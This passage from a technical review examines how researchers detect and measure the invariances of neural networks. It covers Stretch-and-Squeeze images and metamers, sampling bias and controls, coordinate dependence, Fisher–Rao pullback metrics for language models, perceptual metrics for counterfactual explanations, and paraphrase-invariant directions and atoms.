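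With the same network, units, generator and optimiser, the method found different kinds of invariance depending on which stage it stretched. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching the middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching the late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. Without the stretching objective, the images still excited the unit but were no further from the reference in pixel space than the random starting images.

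Estimates of dimension show the influence of the search even more clearly. For the unit that detects chickadees, the researchers produced 500 images at each stage. A method that allows for curved surfaces estimated that each collection had 10 to 30 dimensions, while principal component analysis needed 230 to 340 components to explain 95% of the variation. But wherever the unit's gradient is not zero, holding its activation constant removes only one dimension, so its level set has 150,527 dimensions in the space of 224-by-224 colour images, or up to 4,095 among the images the generator can make. Both estimates therefore describe the extreme images the search selected, which are a small part of what the unit ignores.

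### Comparing the images with metamers

In a recognition test, 25 people saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose one of 12 categories. The references were now natural photographs. At every stage, people recognised the adversarially trained network's images more often than the standard network's. But they recognised the adversarially trained network's images less often when the stretched stage was deeper. They recognised the standard network's images more often at the late layer than at the middle layer or the pixels.

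Tausani and colleagues also used Feather and colleagues' method to make metamers of the same photographs, then had other networks classify both sets. The table gives the average accuracy of six adversarially trained observer networks, whose answers on the Stretch-and-Squeeze images correlated strongly with people's.

| Network under study | Method | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
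| Standard | Metamers | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
| Standard | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Metamers | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

For the standard network's late layer, metamers are mostly unrecognisable, while Stretch-and-Squeeze produces mostly recognisable images. These results are compatible because a metamer has to match all 25,088 of the layer's activations, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze tries to change those activations as much as possible while preserving one category score. The predicted label may still change, because another category's score can rise above the preserved one. A network could easily ignore noise-like changes at its late layer and also give a high "cup" score to cups seen from many angles.

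Another difference is that metamer searches change pixels directly, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze can only produce images that its generator can make. Tausani and colleagues observe that their images lack the fine patterns that usually appear when researchers synthesise inputs to excite standard networks, and infer that the generator strongly biases the search towards natural images. Some of the 63.6% may therefore be due to the generator.

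Stretch-and-Squeeze images were much further from the reference than metamers were, as their objective requires. In the late layer of the adversarially trained network, the average distance was 406 for Stretch-and-Squeeze and 8 for metamers, compared with 239 between two photographs of the same category. In the standard network, the corresponding distances were 858, 357 and 385. The standard network's metamers were therefore almost as far from their references as another photograph of the same category would be, which makes the 12.1% weak evidence about what that network ignores. Feather and colleagues' original metamers are better evidence because they had to pass checks on how closely they matched their references.

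Whether recognition falls for adversarially trained networks also depends on the type of training. The network in the table was trained to resist changes of limited ℓ₂ size. For a network trained against ℓ∞ changes, similarly trained observers recognised the images equally well or better as the stretched stage became deeper.

### One pair or most of the set

An existence claim, such as "this model cannot tell these two images apart", needs only one verified example, however the researcher found it. A biased search can even help. The adversarial regulariser steers the search towards pairs that match inside the network but look different to people, so it should find a bad invariance sooner than an unbiased search would.

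Researchers have to verify that the two inputs' representations match, as well as that the inputs look different. The representations (10, 0) and (10, 0.1) differ by only 1% of their length, but if the next layer multiplies the second number by 100, that layer's output changes by 10. Researchers should also compare the later layers and the final output, and state how small a difference must be to count as a match.

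A claim about what is typical, such as "most images that this model treats as the same look like noise", also needs a rule for how often each image counts. Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, write this rule as

p(x | h) ∝ p(x) if φ(x) = h, and 0 otherwise,

where φ(x) is the representation, h is its target value and p(x) is a distribution over inputs that the researcher chooses. It might describe ordinary photographs or, in a safety test, contain many dangerous cases. Changing p(x) can change which invariances are typical without any change to the model.

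Calling the images "uniformly distributed" doesn't avoid this choice. For example, the function that equals −10x for negative x and x otherwise has output 1 at two points, −0.1 and 1. Counting the two points equally gives −0.1 a share of 50%. Drawing uniformly from all inputs whose output is within a small distance of 1 gives a point near −0.1 about 9% of the time, because the function is ten times steeper there, which makes the band of nearly matching inputs ten times narrower. Gradient descent in small steps, from starting points spread evenly between −1 and 3, reaches −0.1 in 25% of runs.

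*Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (Bruna and Mallat, 2018) studied this problem for textures and physical processes. It proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent from random noise reaches the set of matching inputs but generally does not sample that set uniformly. The search does preserve some symmetries. For example, if shifting an image sideways changes neither the measurements to be matched nor the probability of a starting image, the search returns each shifted version equally often. *Mean-Field Microcanonical Gradient Descent* (Häggbom, Karlsmark and Andén, 2024) showed that the descent often loses more variety than necessary, so a collection of results can make the set look narrower than it is. The paper's remedy, tested on financial time series, is to move several weakly linked samples together.

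Rousselot and colleagues built a test in which the right distribution is known. They coloured handwritten digits so that the background colour determined the digit's colour, and studied a model that removes the colours. The model ignores any change from one permitted pair of colours to another. The researchers could therefore measure separately how closely the samples matched and whether each background colour appeared as often as it should.

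One of their methods uses a pretrained diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and corrects each step towards the target representation. It matched the target much more closely than generators trained for the task, though the best of those reproduced the colour frequencies slightly better. The frequencies became less accurate when the diffusion model was trained on digits whose two colours were independent. The background colours in its training data had the same distribution as before, but the search now had to replace forbidden colour pairs, which it could do by changing the background. Which invariances appeared typical therefore depended on the generator's training.

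The same distinction matters for a medical example in the paper. The researchers started with an X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side and sampled images with similar representations in the vision encoder of Qwen-2B, a model that answers questions about images. All the samples they show have the heart on the usual left side. A close enough match between the representations would prove that the encoder can fail to distinguish the two anatomies. But the samples do not show that the encoder is biased toward the left, because a generator trained mostly on ordinary X-rays would produce mostly left-sided hearts even if the encoder ignored the side completely.

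The strongest claim is that a list of invariances is complete, for example that a classifier ignores only brightness and pose. Sampling can refute this claim with one counterexample but can never prove it. If the samples are drawn independently from a stated p(x | h), however, a researcher can put an upper limit on how often exceptions occur.

### Checking that a finding survives a different search

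A positive control tests whether the search can find a known invariance, as in the coloured digits. A negative control uses a network that discards nothing, such as one made entirely of reversible layers. A search that matches this network's whole representation of an image should return the original image. If it returns noise, it has failed to converge, and similar noise from another network would be poor evidence of an invariance.

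The quality of the match needs a reference point too. Rousselot and colleagues compare each sample with the nearest real image in the dataset, as measured by the model's representation. If a sample matches no better than that image, it tells us little that we could not have learned from the dataset. Researchers should also report the match separately from the regulariser, because with a strong regulariser the total loss can fall while the match gets worse.

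Next, the researcher can change the search while keeping the model and the required match the same. The search can start from different images, such as noise, plain grey or unrelated photographs, and it can move through a different space. When Rousselot and colleagues refined samples by gradient descent on pixels, the search reduced the mismatch by altering individual pixels, much like an adversarial attack. When they adjusted an autoencoder's internal code instead, the search corrected the colours and kept the digit's shape.

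The single-network metamers of Lukas and colleagues are a partial check of this kind. Their search started close to plain grey and used a steadily shrinking step size, so the poor recognition of late-layer metamers does not depend on Feather and colleagues' exact settings. But both searches used gradient descent on pixels and the same measure of mismatch, so they share most of the biases that a critic would question.

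A harder test is to repeat the search with regularisers that have opposite aims. For the standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, alignment was no higher than 21% even when the search favoured images that make sense to people, so the finding that this network has many invariances that people don't share still holds. The adversarially trained network's scores ranged from 0.3% to 79% depending on the regulariser, which undermines the claim that its invariances are generally human-like. Asking people to judge the images that produced the 0.3% score would show how much of the drop comes from flaws in LPIPS.

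Changing the targets can test a comparison between models. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the target photographs with two kinds of random noise, people's scores fell, but the four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks stayed in the same order. Running the search on an untrained copy of each network would also help. If the copy gave similar images, the invariance would come from the architecture or the search, not from training.

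For metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze, the most informative experiment would vary the target and the generator separately. It would run four searches, either matching the whole late layer or preserving a single category score, each with and without the generator. Either all four would use the same stretching objective or none would use one. If the images became recognisable whenever the search used the generator, the generator would be the likely cause. If they became recognisable only when the search preserved a single score, the difference between the two methods' results would come mainly from what each method holds constant in the network.

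## Which measure of distance and sameness to use

Exact invariance needs no measure of distance, because f(x + v) either equals f(x) or does not. But most findings about what a network ignores are matters of degree. For example, a layer may respond weakly in one direction, two representations may nearly match, or one model may be closer to human perception than another. These findings depend on how the investigator measures distance between inputs, activations or outputs. Any description of a representation's "real geometry" also assumes a measure, and a different measure can make different directions look sensitive.

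### Rescaling one hidden coordinate

In the cylinder example, the hidden layer computes (x₁², x₂²) and the last step adds the two numbers. Suppose that someone multiplies the first hidden number by 10 and makes the last step divide it by 10 before adding. Every input still has the same output, but the hidden layer looks different:

| At the input (3, 4, 0) | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden representation | (9, 16) | (90, 16) |
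| Hidden layer's sensitivity to x₁ | 6 | 60 |
| Hidden layer's sensitivity to x₂ | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden layer's sensitivity to x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden distance to (√12, 4, 0) | 3 | 30 |
| Hidden distance to (3, √21, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The most sensitive input direction changes from x₂ to x₁, and the nearest neighbour changes too. Only the zero for x₃ is unaffected.

The same thing happens between the hidden layer and the output. Originally, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden numbers is (1, 1), so they seem equally important. After rescaling, the gradient is (0.1, 1), so the second number seems ten times as important as the first. The null direction (1, −1) becomes (10, −1), which is the same change written in the new units. Changing coordinates therefore exactly preserves what the network ignores, but can change the ranking of what it responds to.

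*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves how much the last hidden layers of two models can differ when their outputs are the same. Suppose each model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix to get the output scores, and the two models' scores agree for every input. If the hidden states span all the available dimensions and both matrices have full rank, one invertible matrix converts every hidden state of the first model into that of the second. If the last step also adds a constant to each score, the conversion may include a shift. The models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates.

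The choice of coordinates affects probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. After a linear change of coordinates, every linear probe has an equivalent linear probe that gives the same scores, but the new probe may need more coordinates. For example, suppose a property depends only on h₁. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with u = h₁ + h₂ and w = h₁ − h₂, the property depends on both new coordinates, because h₁ = (u + w)/2. The claim that only one unit carries a property can be true and useful for editing a particular network, but it depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the information in the activations.

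### Measuring distance between outputs

One way out is to measure a change in activations by its effect on the output. For a language model, the output is a probability distribution over the next token. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures the distance between two such distributions p and q with the Fisher–Rao metric,

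d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σₐ √(pₐqₐ),

where the sum runs over all tokens a. A theorem by Chentsov singles out this metric: apart from its overall scale, it is the only one that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information.

Other measures give different answers. The table compares two changes when there are only two possible tokens.

| Change in one token's probability | Ordinary distance | Fisher–Rao distance | Change in log-odds |
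|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.70 |

The second change is as large as the first by ordinary distance, about four times as large by Fisher–Rao distance and nearly 18 times as large in log-odds. The investigator also has to define the output. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this direction is null if the output is the probabilities but not if it is the scores.

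Picozzi pulls the Fisher–Rao metric back to a hidden layer. For a small change δ to an activation, the prediction is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ,

where KL is the divergence between the old and new output distributions. The matrix G is JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the final hidden state and H measures how strongly small changes in that state affect the probabilities. Picozzi compared the prediction with the measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Like any local approximation, the formula must hold for small enough steps, and here it also held for steps large enough to measure.

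The metric can also show when a model largely ignores a strongly active internal feature. Picozzi switched off single features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a 410-million-parameter model. Across 303 interventions, the predicted effect had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in output, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. The test covered only 57 features in one layer.

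Another use is to change one behaviour while disturbing the rest of the output as little as possible. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the target rises by one unit per unit of movement in either coordinate. The shortest step that raises the target by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted divergence of 12.6. The step (0.01, 0.99) also raises the target by 1, but its predicted divergence is only 0.5 because it moves mostly along the coordinate to which the output is less sensitive. In real models, Picozzi compared paths that recomputed the best direction after every step. For the same effect on the target, paths based on the Fisher–Rao metric accumulated about 11 to 127 times less divergence than paths based on ordinary distance. For single steps, the advantage averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted value at three increasing step sizes.

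### What the output metric leaves open

The pulled-back metric solves the problem in the rescaled network. When the hidden coordinates change, G changes with them, so every change to the activation keeps the same length.

The coordinates matter again when a method has to choose between directions that the model ignores. G assigns these directions a length of zero, so G can't be used to rank them, and it lacks the inverse needed to compute the best step. Picozzi therefore adds a term αR, where R is a second measure of distance and α sets its weight. In the experiments, R is ordinary distance in the model's own hidden coordinates. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and converted R to match, the step stayed the same to within 10⁻¹². Using ordinary distance in the new coordinates instead changed the step's direction substantially. The output distribution therefore determines how much a step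 disturbs the model, but choosing between equally harmless steps also requires a choice of R.

The metric also doesn't show how a model reaches its output. Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence openings, computed the distances between each model's responses to different openings, and tested whether these distances ranked pairs of openings in the same order across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances between outputs and 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations. Random changes of hidden coordinates lowered the second correlation but not the first. Models that predict the same text well must have similar outputs, as Picozzi also proves under stated conditions, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that the models discard the same information internally.

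The Fisher–Rao metric also does not depend on what the tokens mean. Moving one percentage point of probability from "big" to "large" counts the same as moving it from "5" to "50" in a sentence about a drug dose, if the starting probabilities are the same. Two prompts with unrelated meanings can be close together because the same word is likely to follow both. Picozzi compared models' sentence completions with people's using a separate measure, in which completions with similar meanings are close together.

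### Measures taken from a task or another model

Even with a fixed measure, the changes a network ignores can depend on which of its outputs is examined. VGGT, a vision transformer that reconstructs 3D scenes, has separate decoders for camera position and depth. Bond and colleagues derived a different pullback metric from each. The camera decoder returns nine numbers per view, so at most nine independent directions can affect its output to first order. For the depth decoder, the effective number of sensitive directions was 282. A change in features can therefore affect one decoder's output but not the other's.

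The tasks also differ in how sensitivity is spread across an image's tokens. A few tokens account for most of the sensitivity of the vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise an image. A small network that scores each token separately predicted the tokens' importance with a rank correlation of 0.998. For a model that estimates depth, the sensitivity is spread almost evenly, and the same kind of network reached only about 0.20.

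Bond and colleagues used these measurements to choose which tokens to remove from a frozen depth model. When they removed half of the tokens, their method added 25% less error than a selection based on ToMe, an existing method that looks for tokens with similar features. ToMe remained competitive when they removed only a few. This is evidence about depth estimation, and it gives no reason to discard the same tokens for another task.

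Taking the metric from a model can cause problems when the aim is to measure similarity as people see it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, study counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ for a classifier to give another answer. The usual method looks for an input x that minimises

r(x*, x) + λℓ(f(x), y′),

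where x* is the original input, r is a measure of distance, and ℓ is the classifier's error on the desired label y′. The search for adversarial examples has the same form, so with pixel distance as r the result may explain nothing to a person.

A metric pulled back from an ordinary classifier's features doesn't solve this, because it inherits the classifier's weaknesses. It can place two photographs far apart although they look identical, or close together although they look different. For example, if the classifier's confidence in "goose" never changes along a path from a goose to a terrier, the path has zero length under a metric based on that confidence. The zero length correctly reflects what the classifier ignores, but people would not consider the change small.

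Zaher and colleagues therefore take their metric from a different network, one trained to resist adversarial changes:

G_R(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Jₖ(x)ᵀJₖ(x).

Here Jₖ is the Jacobian of that network's k-th chosen layer, and Nₖ is the number of activations in the layer. Including Nₖ keeps large layers from dominating. The method uses an image generator to construct a short path under this metric from the original image to a real example of the desired category. It then moves the endpoint closer to the original while keeping the new label. In tests on three image datasets, it outperformed earlier methods.

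The explanation now depends on two networks, the classifier under study and the one that supplies the distance. The second network approximates human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does, but it is not a neutral replacement for them. It may ignore things that people notice, as adversarially trained models did in the experiments on handwritten digits.

### Learning what counts as the same meaning

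None of these metrics defines meaning, so some researchers define it through examples. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around an original sentence, the anchor. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?" A small change of meaning gives a question about the national currency, and a large one gives a question about the longest river in South America. Each group has 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. The researchers used half of each to find directions and the rest for testing.

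At a given layer, they recorded how each edit moved the representation of the last token away from the anchor's. They averaged the squared movements into two matrices, S_p for paraphrases and S_c for changes of meaning, then solved the generalised eigenvalue problem

S_c v = λS_p v.

For each solution v, λ is the average squared movement along v caused by changes of meaning, divided by that caused by paraphrases. Suppose paraphrases produce average squared movements of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, while changes of meaning produce 8 and 9. The ratios are 2 and 9, so the method ranks the second direction higher, although the first has more movement in total. Dasgupta and colleagues call directions with a high ratio invariant because they are stable under paraphrase. The model does not ignore these directions, since changes of meaning cause large movements along them.

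In principle, the ratio does not depend on the hidden coordinates, because rescaling a coordinate affects both matrices equally. But ten paraphrases can cover at most ten of the roughly 4,000 dimensions in most of these models. The denominator would be zero in the remaining dimensions, so the researchers add a small constant in every direction, which makes the ratio depend on the coordinates. A very high ratio may therefore mean only that none of the ten paraphrases moved the representation in that direction.

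To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the anchor's component along those directions with the corresponding component from another sentence, the donor. They also tried replacing the rest of the representation. The table gives the divergence between the next-token predictions before and after replacement, as a range over nine models.

| Part replaced | Donor sentence | Divergence |
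|---|---|---|
| Invariant directions | Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| Invariant directions | Different meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 |
| Invariant directions | Different group | 0.974–0.986 |
| Everything else | Paraphrase | 0.118–0.149 |
| Everything else | Different meaning, same group | 0.109–0.138 |

The first three rows show that replacing the invariant part affects the output much more when the donor has a different meaning. This is partly a result of the method, which picks directions along which paraphrases move the representation very little, so replacing that part with a paraphrase's is usually a small change. The researchers did not match the sizes of the replacements. The fourth row shows that the models do not ignore the rest of the representation, because replacing it affects the output even when the donor has the same meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the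 rest probably mixes wording with some meaning.

### Invariant atoms

A set of directions like this defines a subspace, but many different sets of axes can describe the same subspace. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) looked for preferred axes that many sentences share. For each of seven models, it learned 256 directions, called atoms, and represented each change of meaning with at most 32 of them. Training rewards atoms that can reconstruct the movements caused by changes of meaning, and penalises atoms that respond to paraphrases or point in similar directions to each other.

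Selectivity is the atoms' squared response to a change of meaning divided by their average squared response to paraphrases in the same group. It ranged from 1.05 to 2.05 across the models. For directions chosen only because activations vary most along them, selectivity was always below 1, so those directions responded more to wording than to meaning.

Selectivity varied widely between kinds of edit, which the averages don't show. In the four models for which Ahtesham and Zhong give details, it was between 1.69 and 4.82 for negation but only 0.49 to 0.58 for replacing one thing with another, such as dolphins with whales. The atoms therefore responded about half as strongly to these replacements as to paraphrases. If selectivity defined sameness, the replacements would count as smaller changes than paraphrases.

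Ahtesham and Zhong took a sentence with a changed meaning and removed the atoms' contribution from its representation, which should make the model's prediction more like its prediction for the anchor. In the median case, this closed between 7% and 29% of the gap between the two predictions, depending on the model. Equally large changes along unused atoms, a control for size that the earlier experiment lacked, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the atoms influence predictions, though most of the gap remained.

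The evidence that the axes themselves are special is weaker. In five training runs from the same starting point, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.77, and fewer than half had a similarity above 0.9. The researchers do not claim that the atoms are unique. They also rescale every hidden coordinate to a standard spread before training, which would undo the multiplication by 10 in the cylinder example but not a change that mixes coordinates. The preference for perpendicular atoms depends on the coordinates too. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 makes them (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are nearly parallel.

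### The edits define the sameness

Both methods were meant to find structure in the model, but they start from edits that someone specified in advance, as the behavioural tests in CheckList do. Ahtesham and Zhong used eight styles of paraphrase and seven types of meaning change, and a language model wrote the sentences. The atoms still generalised beyond their training examples. When they left two styles of paraphrase out of training, selectivity for those styles stayed above 1 in every model.

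The source of the edits still had a large effect. For Gemma, selectivity was 1.42 when Mistral-7B wrote the training and test sentences and 8.94 when Qwen2.5-7B wrote them, although Gemma's weights were the same in both cases. Atoms trained on Qwen's sentences also kept only 31% to 68% of their selectivity when tested on Mistral's, depending on the model under study. A selectivity score therefore reflects the collection of edits as well as the model.

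Some edits are hard to classify. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of changing "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" to "I saw the man with a telescope", which could also mean that the speaker used the telescope. Other edits preserve meaning for one task but not for another. Ahtesham and Zhong treat a casual rewording as irrelevant variation, which is reasonable for a system that answers factual questions, but a model that checks whether an email is polite enough to send should respond to it.

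### Whether one measure can be right

Once an investigator has defined the output, all measures that detect every change in it give the same null directions. Rankings of sensitive directions, near-matches and degrees of similarity still depend on the measure. Chentsov's theorem singles out the Fisher–Rao metric, but only for comparing probability distributions as statistical objects. The theorem is not a reason for a hospital to use that metric if it cares far more about a wrong dose than about a change of synonym.

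The right measure depends on the purpose, but for a given purpose some measures are better than others, and their predictions can be tested. The Fisher–Rao metric predicts how far a small change to an activation will move the next-token probabilities, and Picozzi's measurements support this prediction. A metric for human vision should predict which distortions people notice, and the deeper layers of VGG16 did badly on that test.

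Investigators can also check whether their choice of measure matters by repeating the analysis with another reasonable one. For VGGT's camera decoder, Bond and colleagues replaced ordinary distance with one that respects the geometry of rotations. The two rankings of token importance had a correlation of 0.995, so the choice between these two distances hardly affects the ranking for this decoder. In the cylinder example, by contrast, counting the hidden layer's first coordinate ten times as heavily would reverse the order of x₁ and x₂.
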